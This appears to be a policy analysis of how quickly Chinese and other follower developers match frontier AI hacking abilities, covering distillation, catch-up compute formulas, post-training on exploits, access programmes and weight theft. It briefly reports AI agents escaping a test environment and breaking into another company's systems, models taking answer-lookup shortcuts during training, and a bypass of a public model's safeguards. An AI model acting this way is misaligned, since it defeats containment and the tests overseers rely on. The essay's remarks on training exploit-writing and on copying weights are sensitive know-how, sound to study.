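The strongest objection to relying on refusals comes from Anthropic's own research, which found that a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. This makes sense for hacking, since writing an exploit draws on general skills such as reading code closely and carrying out a long plan. A company could therefore improve its model's hacking by collecting only ordinary programming sessions. Anthropic published no data with this finding, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is large, The Decoder's explanation of Kimi K3 looks less convincing, because K3 should have gained some hacking ability from Claude's programming answers.

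Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits in under five months, which gives a rough idea of how much protection restricted access provided in 2026. If Anthropic is right that nobody tried to copy Mythos, Z.ai may instead have copied a less protected model, benefited indirectly from general reasoning data, or trained the skill itself.

### How many months copying saves

None of the accusers has given a figure for how much time distillation saves. Anthropic says only that it gives a competitor powerful abilities in "a fraction of the time" that independent development would take. The lags that Epoch AI and the other evaluators publish don't isolate the effect of distillation either, because they measure the total delay from all causes.

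A controlled experiment could measure how much time distillation saves. A developer would make two copies of a partly trained model and give both the same amount of further training, but include a leading model's answers in only one copy's training. Suppose the copy trained on the answers then scored 40 on a hacking test and the other scored 30. If leading models had taken three months to climb from 30 to 40, distillation would have saved about three months. Anthropic's research on distilled models may include a similar comparison, but the company has released only the conclusion.

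Without such an experiment, AISI's figures allow only a crude estimate. AISI measured a hacking lag of six to ten months in 2025, and of four or five months on short tasks in 2026. If increased distillation caused the whole drop, it shortened the lag by one to six months. The true effect could be smaller, since the followers also had better training methods and more computing power. It could also be larger, because OpenAI had been complaining about distillation since early 2025, so the older lags probably already reflected some benefit from it.

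A follower also can't start distilling a model until it can query it, but it can move quickly after that. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Several of the campaigns Anthropic described lasted two or three weeks, though Anthropic may have seen only part of them. Training and testing take longer, but GLM-5.1's result against Opus 4.6 suggests the whole process can take less than three months. A leader can therefore delay direct copying for as long as it withholds its best hacking model, but can expect copying to start almost immediately after a public release.

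## Catching up without copying

A follower that never queried a leading model would still match that model's ability for less than the leader paid. It knows that the result is possible, and it can use methods that other researchers have published or that new employees bring with them. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls every year, so a company with a small budget can eventually afford to train a model that only the richest companies could afford before.

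### What a follower can skip

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's success shows others that the approach can work, and they put more resources into it. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

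A follower can also skip some of the leader's failed experiments, which could save a lot because AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments rather than on the final training runs that produce their models. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Even when a company knows that a method worked for someone else, it apparently still has to work out how to make it succeed on its own model.

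Researchers who change employers carry some of the missing detail with them, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. Researchers also move toward the leading developers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Publication also helps both sides. When DeepSeek publishes a way of saving computing, OpenAI can use it on far more chips. Epoch AI therefore doubts that the spread of knowledge could make up for the roughly tenfold shortage of computing that many Chinese developers face. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

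### The catch-up formula

The third advantage is easier to put into numbers. Catch-up efficiency, g, is the factor by which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year. Suppose a leader reaches some level using an amount of computing C. After t years, the same level needs only C / gᵗ. A follower that can afford a share k of the leader's computing has kC to spend, so it can match the leader when

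C / gᵗ = kC

Cancelling C and solving for t gives

lag in years = ln(1/k) / ln(g)

If the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing (k = 1/10) and g is 6, the lag is 2.30 / 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The lag is proportional to the logarithm of the gap, so a follower with a hundredth of the computing would be 31 months behind, only twice as long.

The leader benefits from the same falling costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, from a "performance effect", which lets everyone get more from the computing they already have. By the time the follower can afford to train a model at the leader's old level, the leader has used cheaper training to go well beyond it.

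### How fast the cost falls

Estimates of g differ by a factor of twenty, mainly because they measure different things.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two tests of how well a model predicts text. The computing needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, which makes g about 3. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months gives a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, so it leaves out the post-training that produces reasoning models and much of their skill at hacking.

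*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, covers a wider range of abilities. It assumes that a model's ability rises with the logarithm of its training computing, F:

ability = s · ln(F) + b

The slope s is the benefit of extra computing, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find s, the researchers compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in each family share a training recipe but used different amounts of computing. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. For the models with the best methods, whatever their ability, the factor was about 9. Both figures depend on only twelve Llama models, and the three families taken separately gave 5, 4 and 20. The full range for the first figure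 runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of ability on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper identifies the models that reached it with less computing than any before them, then calculates how fast the computing needed fell per year. The median rate was 16× and a weighted average was about 60×, but one level gave almost 30,000×. The first model at that level, xAI's Grok 3, was trained with an unusually large amount of computing, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. The paper's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 percent range from 2× to 200×.

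In the comments on the full version of the post, a critic argued that Grok 3 and one Llama model caused the high figures. The critic withdrew the claim after the author removed both models and got 16 and 44. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers tune recent models to the tests and because reasoning models do more of their computing after training, when someone uses them. But the critic also considered 3 too low, and the critic's forecast for the following year implied a g of about 13.

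| Yearly catch-up efficiency, g | Source | Lag with a tenth of the computing | Computing gap implied by a lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 25 months | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.5 to 5.0 times |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 3.9 to 10.9 times |

The estimates are not fully independent, because Anson Ho of Epoch AI is the first author of the two papers and MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training computing. *A Rosetta Stone* leaves out models known to be distilled from other models, while MIRI keeps them because followers do train on leaders' outputs. The 16 and 60 therefore include some of the benefit of copying, and g should be lower for a follower that did no copying. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess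 of 10, with a range from 2 to 50, which includes post-training, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At a rate of 10, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would be a year behind.

### Why the measured lag is shorter

The last column of the table runs the formula backwards. The computing gap is

1/k = g^(lag in years)

At g = 6, the lag of four to seven months in hacking that AISI reports would mean that the leaders had used only 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computing as the followers, far less than the tenfold difference in spending. A tenfold gap would produce a seven-month lag only if g were 52, and a four-month lag only if g were 1,000. Either costs fall much faster than most estimates, or the formula leaves out something that helps followers.

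It assumes, first, that the follower's computing stays the same while it waits. If the follower increases its computing by a factor c each year, it meets the falling cost partway:

lag in years = ln(1/k) / (ln(g) + ln(c))

where k is the follower's share on the day the leader reached the level. A follower that triples its computing every year would close a tenfold gap in under ten months at g = 6, instead of 15. If the leader triples its computing too, the gap remains tenfold and the lag stays at ten months for each new level. If the leader grows faster, each lag is longer than the one before.

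Distillation would shorten the lag further. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap by "several times". If it cut the gap to a third, and the follower also tripled its computing each year, the lag would be five months, within AISI's range. Both factors of three are illustrative, but the example shows that the measured lags don't require a g of 52 or more.

A company's total spending is also a poor guide to k, because the formula concerns the computing behind one model. Anthropic spends much of its money on experiments and on serving customers, and a follower that makes fewer models can spend a larger share of its budget on each. Epoch AI's estimates for reasoning models do show a gap of about ten times, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that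 an improved version of R1 closed the gap to the first reasoning models in 8.5 months. If that version used about as much computing as the original, the formula gives a g of about 26, between MIRI's two figures. But that value again includes whatever DeepSeek gained by copying.

Some of the omitted factors would slow the follower. It has to learn how the leader's method works and then train a model. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for the training run alone. On that assumption, a follower that could start only after the leader's release would be at least three months behind, however cheap training had become.

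The value of g also differs between small and large training runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less computing than an older design in a very small experiment and about 26 times less in one that was 30 times larger, according to Epoch AI's account of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). A method like that most helps whoever trains the largest models. However, the paper's conclusions about modern models extrapolate from these tiny experiments by five orders of magnitude.

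The formula also treats ability as a single quantity produced by one large training run, but hacking ability may depend less on the size of that run than on the practice the model gets afterward.

### How GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, both use the same base model (the model after pre-training), and "every gain comes from post-training". KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie said the same and put the base at 743 billion parameters. Z.ai could therefore skip pre-training, the longest step in making a new model. By Z.ai's count, GLM-5.2 completed 39 exploits in a six-hour test on *ExploitGym*, and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

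Z.ai planned part of this improvement. Axios reported that the company had the model practise hacking in controlled environments so that it would get better at finding vulnerabilities. In its launch post, quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai says it also shifted its training from coding exercises towards tasks resembling "real units of expert work". But Z.ai says that hacking ability grew faster than it expected as it increased post-training, and the largest gains came in writing exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had deliberately rewarded finding flaws but had not set out to double the model's score on *ExploitBench*. Z.ai calls the result "emergent", which fits the exploit writing better than the discovery of flaws, since the company trained for discovery.

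Anthropic alleges that Z.ai drew on Claude and another American model during June and July. If so, some of GLM-5.3's gain in hacking ability came from copying, and nobody outside Z.ai can tell how much. GLM-5.3 is therefore evidence of how quickly post-training can raise hacking ability, but not of how quickly it can do so without help from a stronger model.

Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a computer can mark the answers. The training needs huge numbers of attempts, so the check on each one has to be quick and reliable. An essay or a business plan needs a human judge, or another model whose judgment may be wrong. Running the program can often confirm a vulnerability, because an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one has probably triggered the flaw. For an exploit, the check can be whether it retrieves a hidden secret, as in *ExploitGym*.

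Companies can also use open-source software to build training exercises. Its developers keep a public history of flaws and repairs, so a company can have its model attack an old version of a program that is known to contain at least one flaw. Partial credit helps with the hardest tasks. If a model completes one exploit in a thousand attempts, it has almost nothing to learn from when the checker rewards only complete exploits. Rewarding intermediate steps as well, such as reading protected memory or escaping from the sandbox, can reinforce progress long before the first full success.

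An automatic check can still reward the wrong thing. Few crashes turn out to be new flaws, as noze's figures showed, so a model trained to cause crashes would mostly learn to cause unimportant ones. Models also find shortcuts, such as looking up the answer. To prevent this when testing GLM-5.3, Z.ai removed the history of code changes from the test machines and restricted internet access. A model trained without such precautions learns to look up answers.

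Whole attacks are harder to practise than single exploits. A run through a simulated company network can take many hours and tens of millions of tokens, and someone has to build the network first. This may be one reason open-weight models are further behind on whole attacks than on shorter tasks.

Post-training could help followers with hacking more than the catch-up formula suggests. The estimates of g generally count only pre-training computing, and according to MIRI's post, post-training probably added less than 10 percent for the vast majority of models in the data. If a few percent more computing can double a model's skill at exploits, a tenfold shortage of computing matters much less for hacking than for general ability. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly says in Fast Company Middle East that the lead is shrinking because much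 of the progress now comes after a model's release, through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or more time to think about each answer.

This advantage may not last. The leading developers can do the same with larger base models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data and training environments, according to Epoch AI. Each new round of post-training on the same base model also probably yields less, so Z.ai will eventually need a larger one.

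### What could widen the lag

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. In the formula, this can lower both k, the follower's share of the leader's computing, and c, the yearly growth in the follower's computing. Halving k adds 4.6 months to the lag at g = 6 but only two at g = 60, so the controls delay followers less if catching up already takes little computing. Slowing the follower's growth can matter as much. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing stopped tripling its own computing each year, its lag would grow from under ten months to 15.

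The evidence so far that the controls have lengthened the lag is weak. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the gap in computing used to train American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total computing had hardly changed. It expected new American data centres to widen the gap in the near term and thought it unlikely to narrow over the next two or three years. Tang Jie had said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", but his company then released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both about four months behind in hacking by CAISI's measure. Either the controls had not yet taken effect or post-training had compensated for them.

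AI that speeds up its developer's research could have a larger effect. The leading companies have the best models and the most chips to run them on, so they could improve faster than their rivals even if the gap in computing stayed the same. In April, Epoch AI judged that the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and that this would probably change within a few years.

Better software makes AI researchers more productive, which helps them improve the software further. How far this could go depends on the size of each improvement. Progress accelerates, even without more chips, if each one is larger than the last, but the effect fades if each is smaller. Published estimates differ on which would happen. Epoch AI adds that a shortage of computing would limit the acceleration if the most valuable methods show their benefits only in large training runs.

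The usual measure of lag would be slow to show such a change. Suppose a follower is four months behind, and the leader suddenly doubles its pace while the follower continues as before. Six months later, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. The follower has reached the level the leader passed one month after speeding up, so its measured lag is five months. But it will need another ten months to reach the leader's current level.

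The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was about four to five months behind in general ability when it came out, but that Chinese models would not reach the level of Mythos Preview until about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Such forecasts assume that past trends continue. In exploit writing, GLM-5.3 was already close to Mythos Preview by September, so the catch-up time forecast for general ability can be far too long for a single skill.

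### What could narrow it

Chinese companies can rent computing abroad or buy smuggled chips, and Epoch AI thinks China's chances of catching up in chips are better over longer periods. Existing limits do not seem to have stopped Kimi K3's developers from building larger models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. But American companies are reportedly working on models of around 10 trillion, so size alone doesn't show that the gap is closing.

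Followers can also use AI to speed up their own research. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matches Anthropic's Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast code for AI chips. Faster code allows more experiments on the same hardware, which helps companies short of chips the most. If the leaders' gains from AI are still modest, the effect for followers should be modest for now too.

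The historical record suggests a shorter lag in general ability. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. In the first era, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the second, the era of reasoning models, they took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. That fits the 4.8 months better than the six, and three eras allow only two comparisons, too few to establish a rate. They also chose the models and tests themselves, and none of the tests for the current era measures hacking.

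Projections of a full catch-up depend on the index used. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems. Post-training works best on tasks like these, which are easy to check automatically, so followers may have improved fastest on them. Exploit writing is also easy to check, so its lag is more likely to shrink than the lag for long attacks on defended networks.

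## Unreleased models, restricted access and stolen weights

AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI count the lag from one release date to another. A government that wants to use a lead needs to know when its own people could first use the stronger model and when the rival's people could first use an equivalent. American developers now have their best models for weeks before release and then offer the most dangerous versions only to vetted customers, so their lead begins earlier than the published dates imply. Chinese developers also have their models before the public does, so the lead ends earlier too, and theft of the stronger model's weights could end it at any time.

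### Time before release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, so rivals' lags behind it are usually measured from April. But Anthropic had given its own staff an early version on February 24, after its first 24-hour review of whether a model might damage the company's internal systems. Counting from February 24 adds 42 days to the lead, and that is a minimum because the model existed in some form during training.

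Many partner companies had also used the model for several weeks before April 7, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and government organisations had tested it for dangerous abilities. The public waited until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class with extra safeguards. That was 105 days after Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview.

OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least 27 days before release, and probably longer, since it hasn't published the date when its staff first used the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in hacking. The company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and began releasing the model on September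 3, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

That month mattered because Astra scored 100 percent on *ExploitBench*, while Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 in the same month. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8. While working on that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

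An unreleased model adds to a state's lead only if the state can use it inside the company. For part of August, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so even its own staff could not use the model freely. The pauses also slowed OpenAI's progress. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it stopped some frontier training for two weeks, and it didn't restart one large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra until August 28. Although delaying a release lengthens the finished model's lead, delaying training gives rivals time to catch up with the next one.

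### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to defenders through Project Glasswing. The first group was 11 outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before attackers had a comparable model.

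On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. They come from over 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also admitted NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

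In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier of a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI had introduced two similar tiers in August under the name Daybreak.

| Developer | Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
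| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, code review, checking repairs |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests with specialised hacking models |

The tiers differ greatly in what a customer can get the model to do. OpenAI compiled a set of requests for advanced hacking work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5 percent of them for an ordinary customer and 2.0 percent for a Blue customer. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0 percent, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). By late November OpenAI also required Red customers to get separate approval for its newest specialised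 model, GPT-6 Cyber.

Both companies check identities and monitor use. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each of those applications with the US government.

When access to a model is restricted, a criminal without a vetted account has to wait for an open-weight model or bypass a public model's safeguards. A rival state faces the same barrier and also can't train its own models on the restricted model's answers, so it has to build the ability some other way. But the companies give access to allied governments and foreign firms, so the lead doesn't belong to the United States alone.

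The lead doesn't automatically belong to the US government either. Curry (2026) reported in *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* that the Trump administration gave Mythos Preview to several departments, including the National Security Agency, the country's main signals-intelligence agency. At the time, the administration was publicly quarrelling with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. Anthropic's published rules for the Cyber Verification Program forbid mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. A disabling strike of the kind Jim Mitre described would break all these rules, so a government would need separate terms with the developer or its own copy of the weights.

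Anthropic probably overestimated how long defenders would keep their head start in one skill, writing exploits. According to Curry, it claimed at the end of May to be six to 18 months ahead of open models. On June 2 it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. Seventy-three days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's own tests then found that the model wrote exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. The June forecast could still prove right for complete attacks, because it was about many companies matching the whole model, and GLM-5.3 is one company's match in one skill.

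### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is available to the public and has safeguards that block dangerous work in hacking and biology, while Mythos 5 is restricted to vetted customers and has those safeguards lifted. Anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards therefore has something close to Mythos 5.

Amazon told the US government that it had found a way to do this, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). On June 12, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could comply only by switching both models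 off for everyone, though its other models stayed on sale. Anthropic called the method simple and argued that similar ones worked on other companies' public models. Outsiders could not judge the government's case because it had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.

Four days after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. No American export order could control copies of a Chinese model on servers around the world. But GLM-5.2 did not replace what the order had removed. CAISI rated it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, and foreigners could still buy that model and the stronger Opus 4.8 from Anthropic. GLM-5.2 did make that level of ability available without a company monitoring its use.

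The government relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). His letter also let those institutions' foreign employees, and Anthropic's, use the model without a licence. On June 30 the government lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

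The order kept both foreign and American users from using Fable 5 for 19 days. It may have slightly delayed rivals who wanted to copy the model's answers. It may also have slowed Anthropic, whose foreign researchers could not use the company's best model for two weeks. Neither effect would change the lead by more than a few weeks.

The precedent could have a larger effect on the lag. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied on June 26 but argued that government approval should not become the norm. If Washington regularly controls who gets a new model, more of the American lead will consist of models that officials can use and the public can't. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review scheme covers certain closed models and apparently no open-weight ones, so it delays only American releases.

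Semafor reported that officials also worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. Curry mentions a report that at least one unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos Preview. A developer can close an account once it discovers the problem, so access of this kind gives a rival a few days or weeks of use. Defenders need wider access, but each additional partner makes such a leak more likely.

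### Chinese models before their weights are public

Z.ai put GLM-5.3 on sale through its own service on August 14 and released the weights about two weeks later. In between, vetted security partners tested whether the model was safe to publish, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The lag ended at the end of August for someone who wanted to run the model without supervision, but it could have ended before August 14 for a Chinese agency with access to Z.ai's systems.

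Nobody outside Z.ai knows how long the company had a finished GLM-5.3 before announcing it. The model is GLM-5.2 with more post-training, and Anthropic alleges that Z.ai was still collecting training material from Claude in July. If that material went into GLM-5.3, the final version was probably only a few weeks old in August. Z.ai would then have had private use of its model for about as long as the six weeks Anthropic had Mythos Preview to itself, or somewhat less. Anthropic's private period makes the true lag longer than the gap between release dates, and Z.ai's makes it shorter. A state's true lead over China could therefore be close to the published figure, even though neither release date shows when the developer first had the model.

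A Chinese model can also be in use before its developer is publicly known. Users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were trying an anonymous model called Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, and published its weights. An evaluator who used the official release date would have dated that model too late.

These corrections amount to weeks as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. The main reason to expect this is political support. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI, and that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking. Open weights also help Chinese companies win foreign customers who won't send their data to a service in China.

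Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that this could change. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, yet by August it treated GLM-5.3's skill at finding and exploiting flaws as a reason to delay publication. It still published the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have required registration for access to their strongest hacking models since the spring. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company was still restricting its newest Mythos model to vetted organisations in November. If the next GLM model is much better at carrying out complete attacks, Z.ai or the Chinese government could decide that two weeks is too short, or that the weights should stay private.

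If Chinese developers stopped releasing model weights, the lag that evaluators can measure would grow, but the lag between states would not change. Criminals and small countries would have to wait longer, while China's agencies could use an unpublished model from the day Z.ai finished it. Foreign evaluators would also lose their best way of testing the models and face limits like those CAISI met when it tested Kimi K3 before the weights came out. The lag for open-weight models would still be an upper limit on China's lag, but it might be so high that it was of little use to strategists.

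### Stolen weights

A state that stole a leading model's weights would lag only by the time needed to copy the files, load them onto suitable computers and get them running. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can move that in under two hours. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the size that American companies are reportedly working towards, would take about 22 hours over the same connection.

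The thief would get more than a customer does. The stolen model would lack the safeguards in the developer's service, and refusal training is cheap to remove. The thief could also use the model's full probabilities for every token to distil it into smaller models, without creating accounts for the developer to ban. It would need enough advanced chips to hold the model in memory and run many copies, so American export controls would still limit how much it could use the files. The stolen copy would improve only if the thief trained it further, while the developer would carry on to the next version.

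*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, published by RAND in May 2024, is the standard account of how to protect weights. It lists 38 ways an attacker might get hold of the files and groups defences into five levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
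| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The strategic argument depends on levels 4 and 5, because a state that believed its rival was months from a disabling cyber weapon would presumably make stealing it a top priority. Nevo and colleagues concluded that defending against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over several years. Their report is more than two years old and describes security before any model could write a browser exploit, but its scale is still useful for judging later claims.

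Anthropic made one such claim in May 2025, when it tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. It aimed the measures at sophisticated non-state attackers, and its policy excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. That is below level 4 on RAND's scale. One measure limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a hundredth of the speed in the example above, a model of 10 trillion parameters would take about 93 days to copy, giving the company far longer to notice the theft. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told several departments to help developers protect their technology against hackers and insiders, but set no security level that developers had to reach.

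In August 2026, after testing Astra, OpenAI announced extra protection and encryption for the weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. By the time it released the model, it was also encrypting checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. An encrypted copy is useless without the key, but the computers that run a model have to decrypt it, so protection also depends on those computers and the people who manage them. OpenAI did not specify in its August announcement which class of attacker the measures are meant to stop. The measures may have brought the company closer to level 4, but it has published too little for outsiders to check.

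The July incident gives some independent evidence about how well these companies control their own systems. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company's infrastructure. A system that fails to contain an AI agent may also fail to stop a foreign intelligence service from getting in, although the two problems are different and OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation and network controls.

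Access programmes add more places where a model's weights must be protected. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to its partners through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service, so the weights were presumably in several companies' data centres, and an intelligence service would need to break into only one to steal them.

The longer a developer keeps a model to itself, the more time thieves have to steal its weights. Few outsiders would know the weights were worth stealing, but a state with a spy in the company might. A thief who copied Mythos Preview on February 24 would have had it six weeks before its announcement and more than five months before GLM-5.3. If the thief worked for a rival state, the American government might not have found out, and could have planned an attack assuming the rival had nothing comparable when it was already using the same model to find flaws in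 its own systems.

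## How many months of sole advantage this leaves

A state would have less time to use its lead than the lags of four to seven months that evaluators publish, because its operators need part of that time to prepare and a rival's agencies may be using a comparable model before anyone abroad hears of it. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for estimating how much time remains, because Anthropic made an unusually large jump in hacking ability with it in April 2026 and other developers have since matched parts of that jump on known dates.

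### How long the Mythos Preview lead lasted

Before April, Anthropic's models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, the model gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the data the processor is working on. That control is a large part of a full exploit.

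According to Anthropic, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it came out, so outsiders could hardly check the size of the jump. *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* appeared over the following weeks. With their results included, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. On that trend, the best model would have reached this level in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the interval. A follower four months behind the trend would need 11 months to reach it, or seven to 17 months using the same interval.

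Some rivals took much less time than that, at least in some skills.

| Model | Available from | Days after April 7 | Level with Mythos Preview in | Still behind in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 23 | 16 | Capture-the-flag puzzles | Exploit writing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 26, approved partners only | 80 | Exploit writing | Whole attacks, on Booz Allen's index |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 14 | 129 | Exploit writing, in Anthropic's tests | Whole attacks |
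| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3 | 149 | Exploit writing, probably whole attacks | No known skill |

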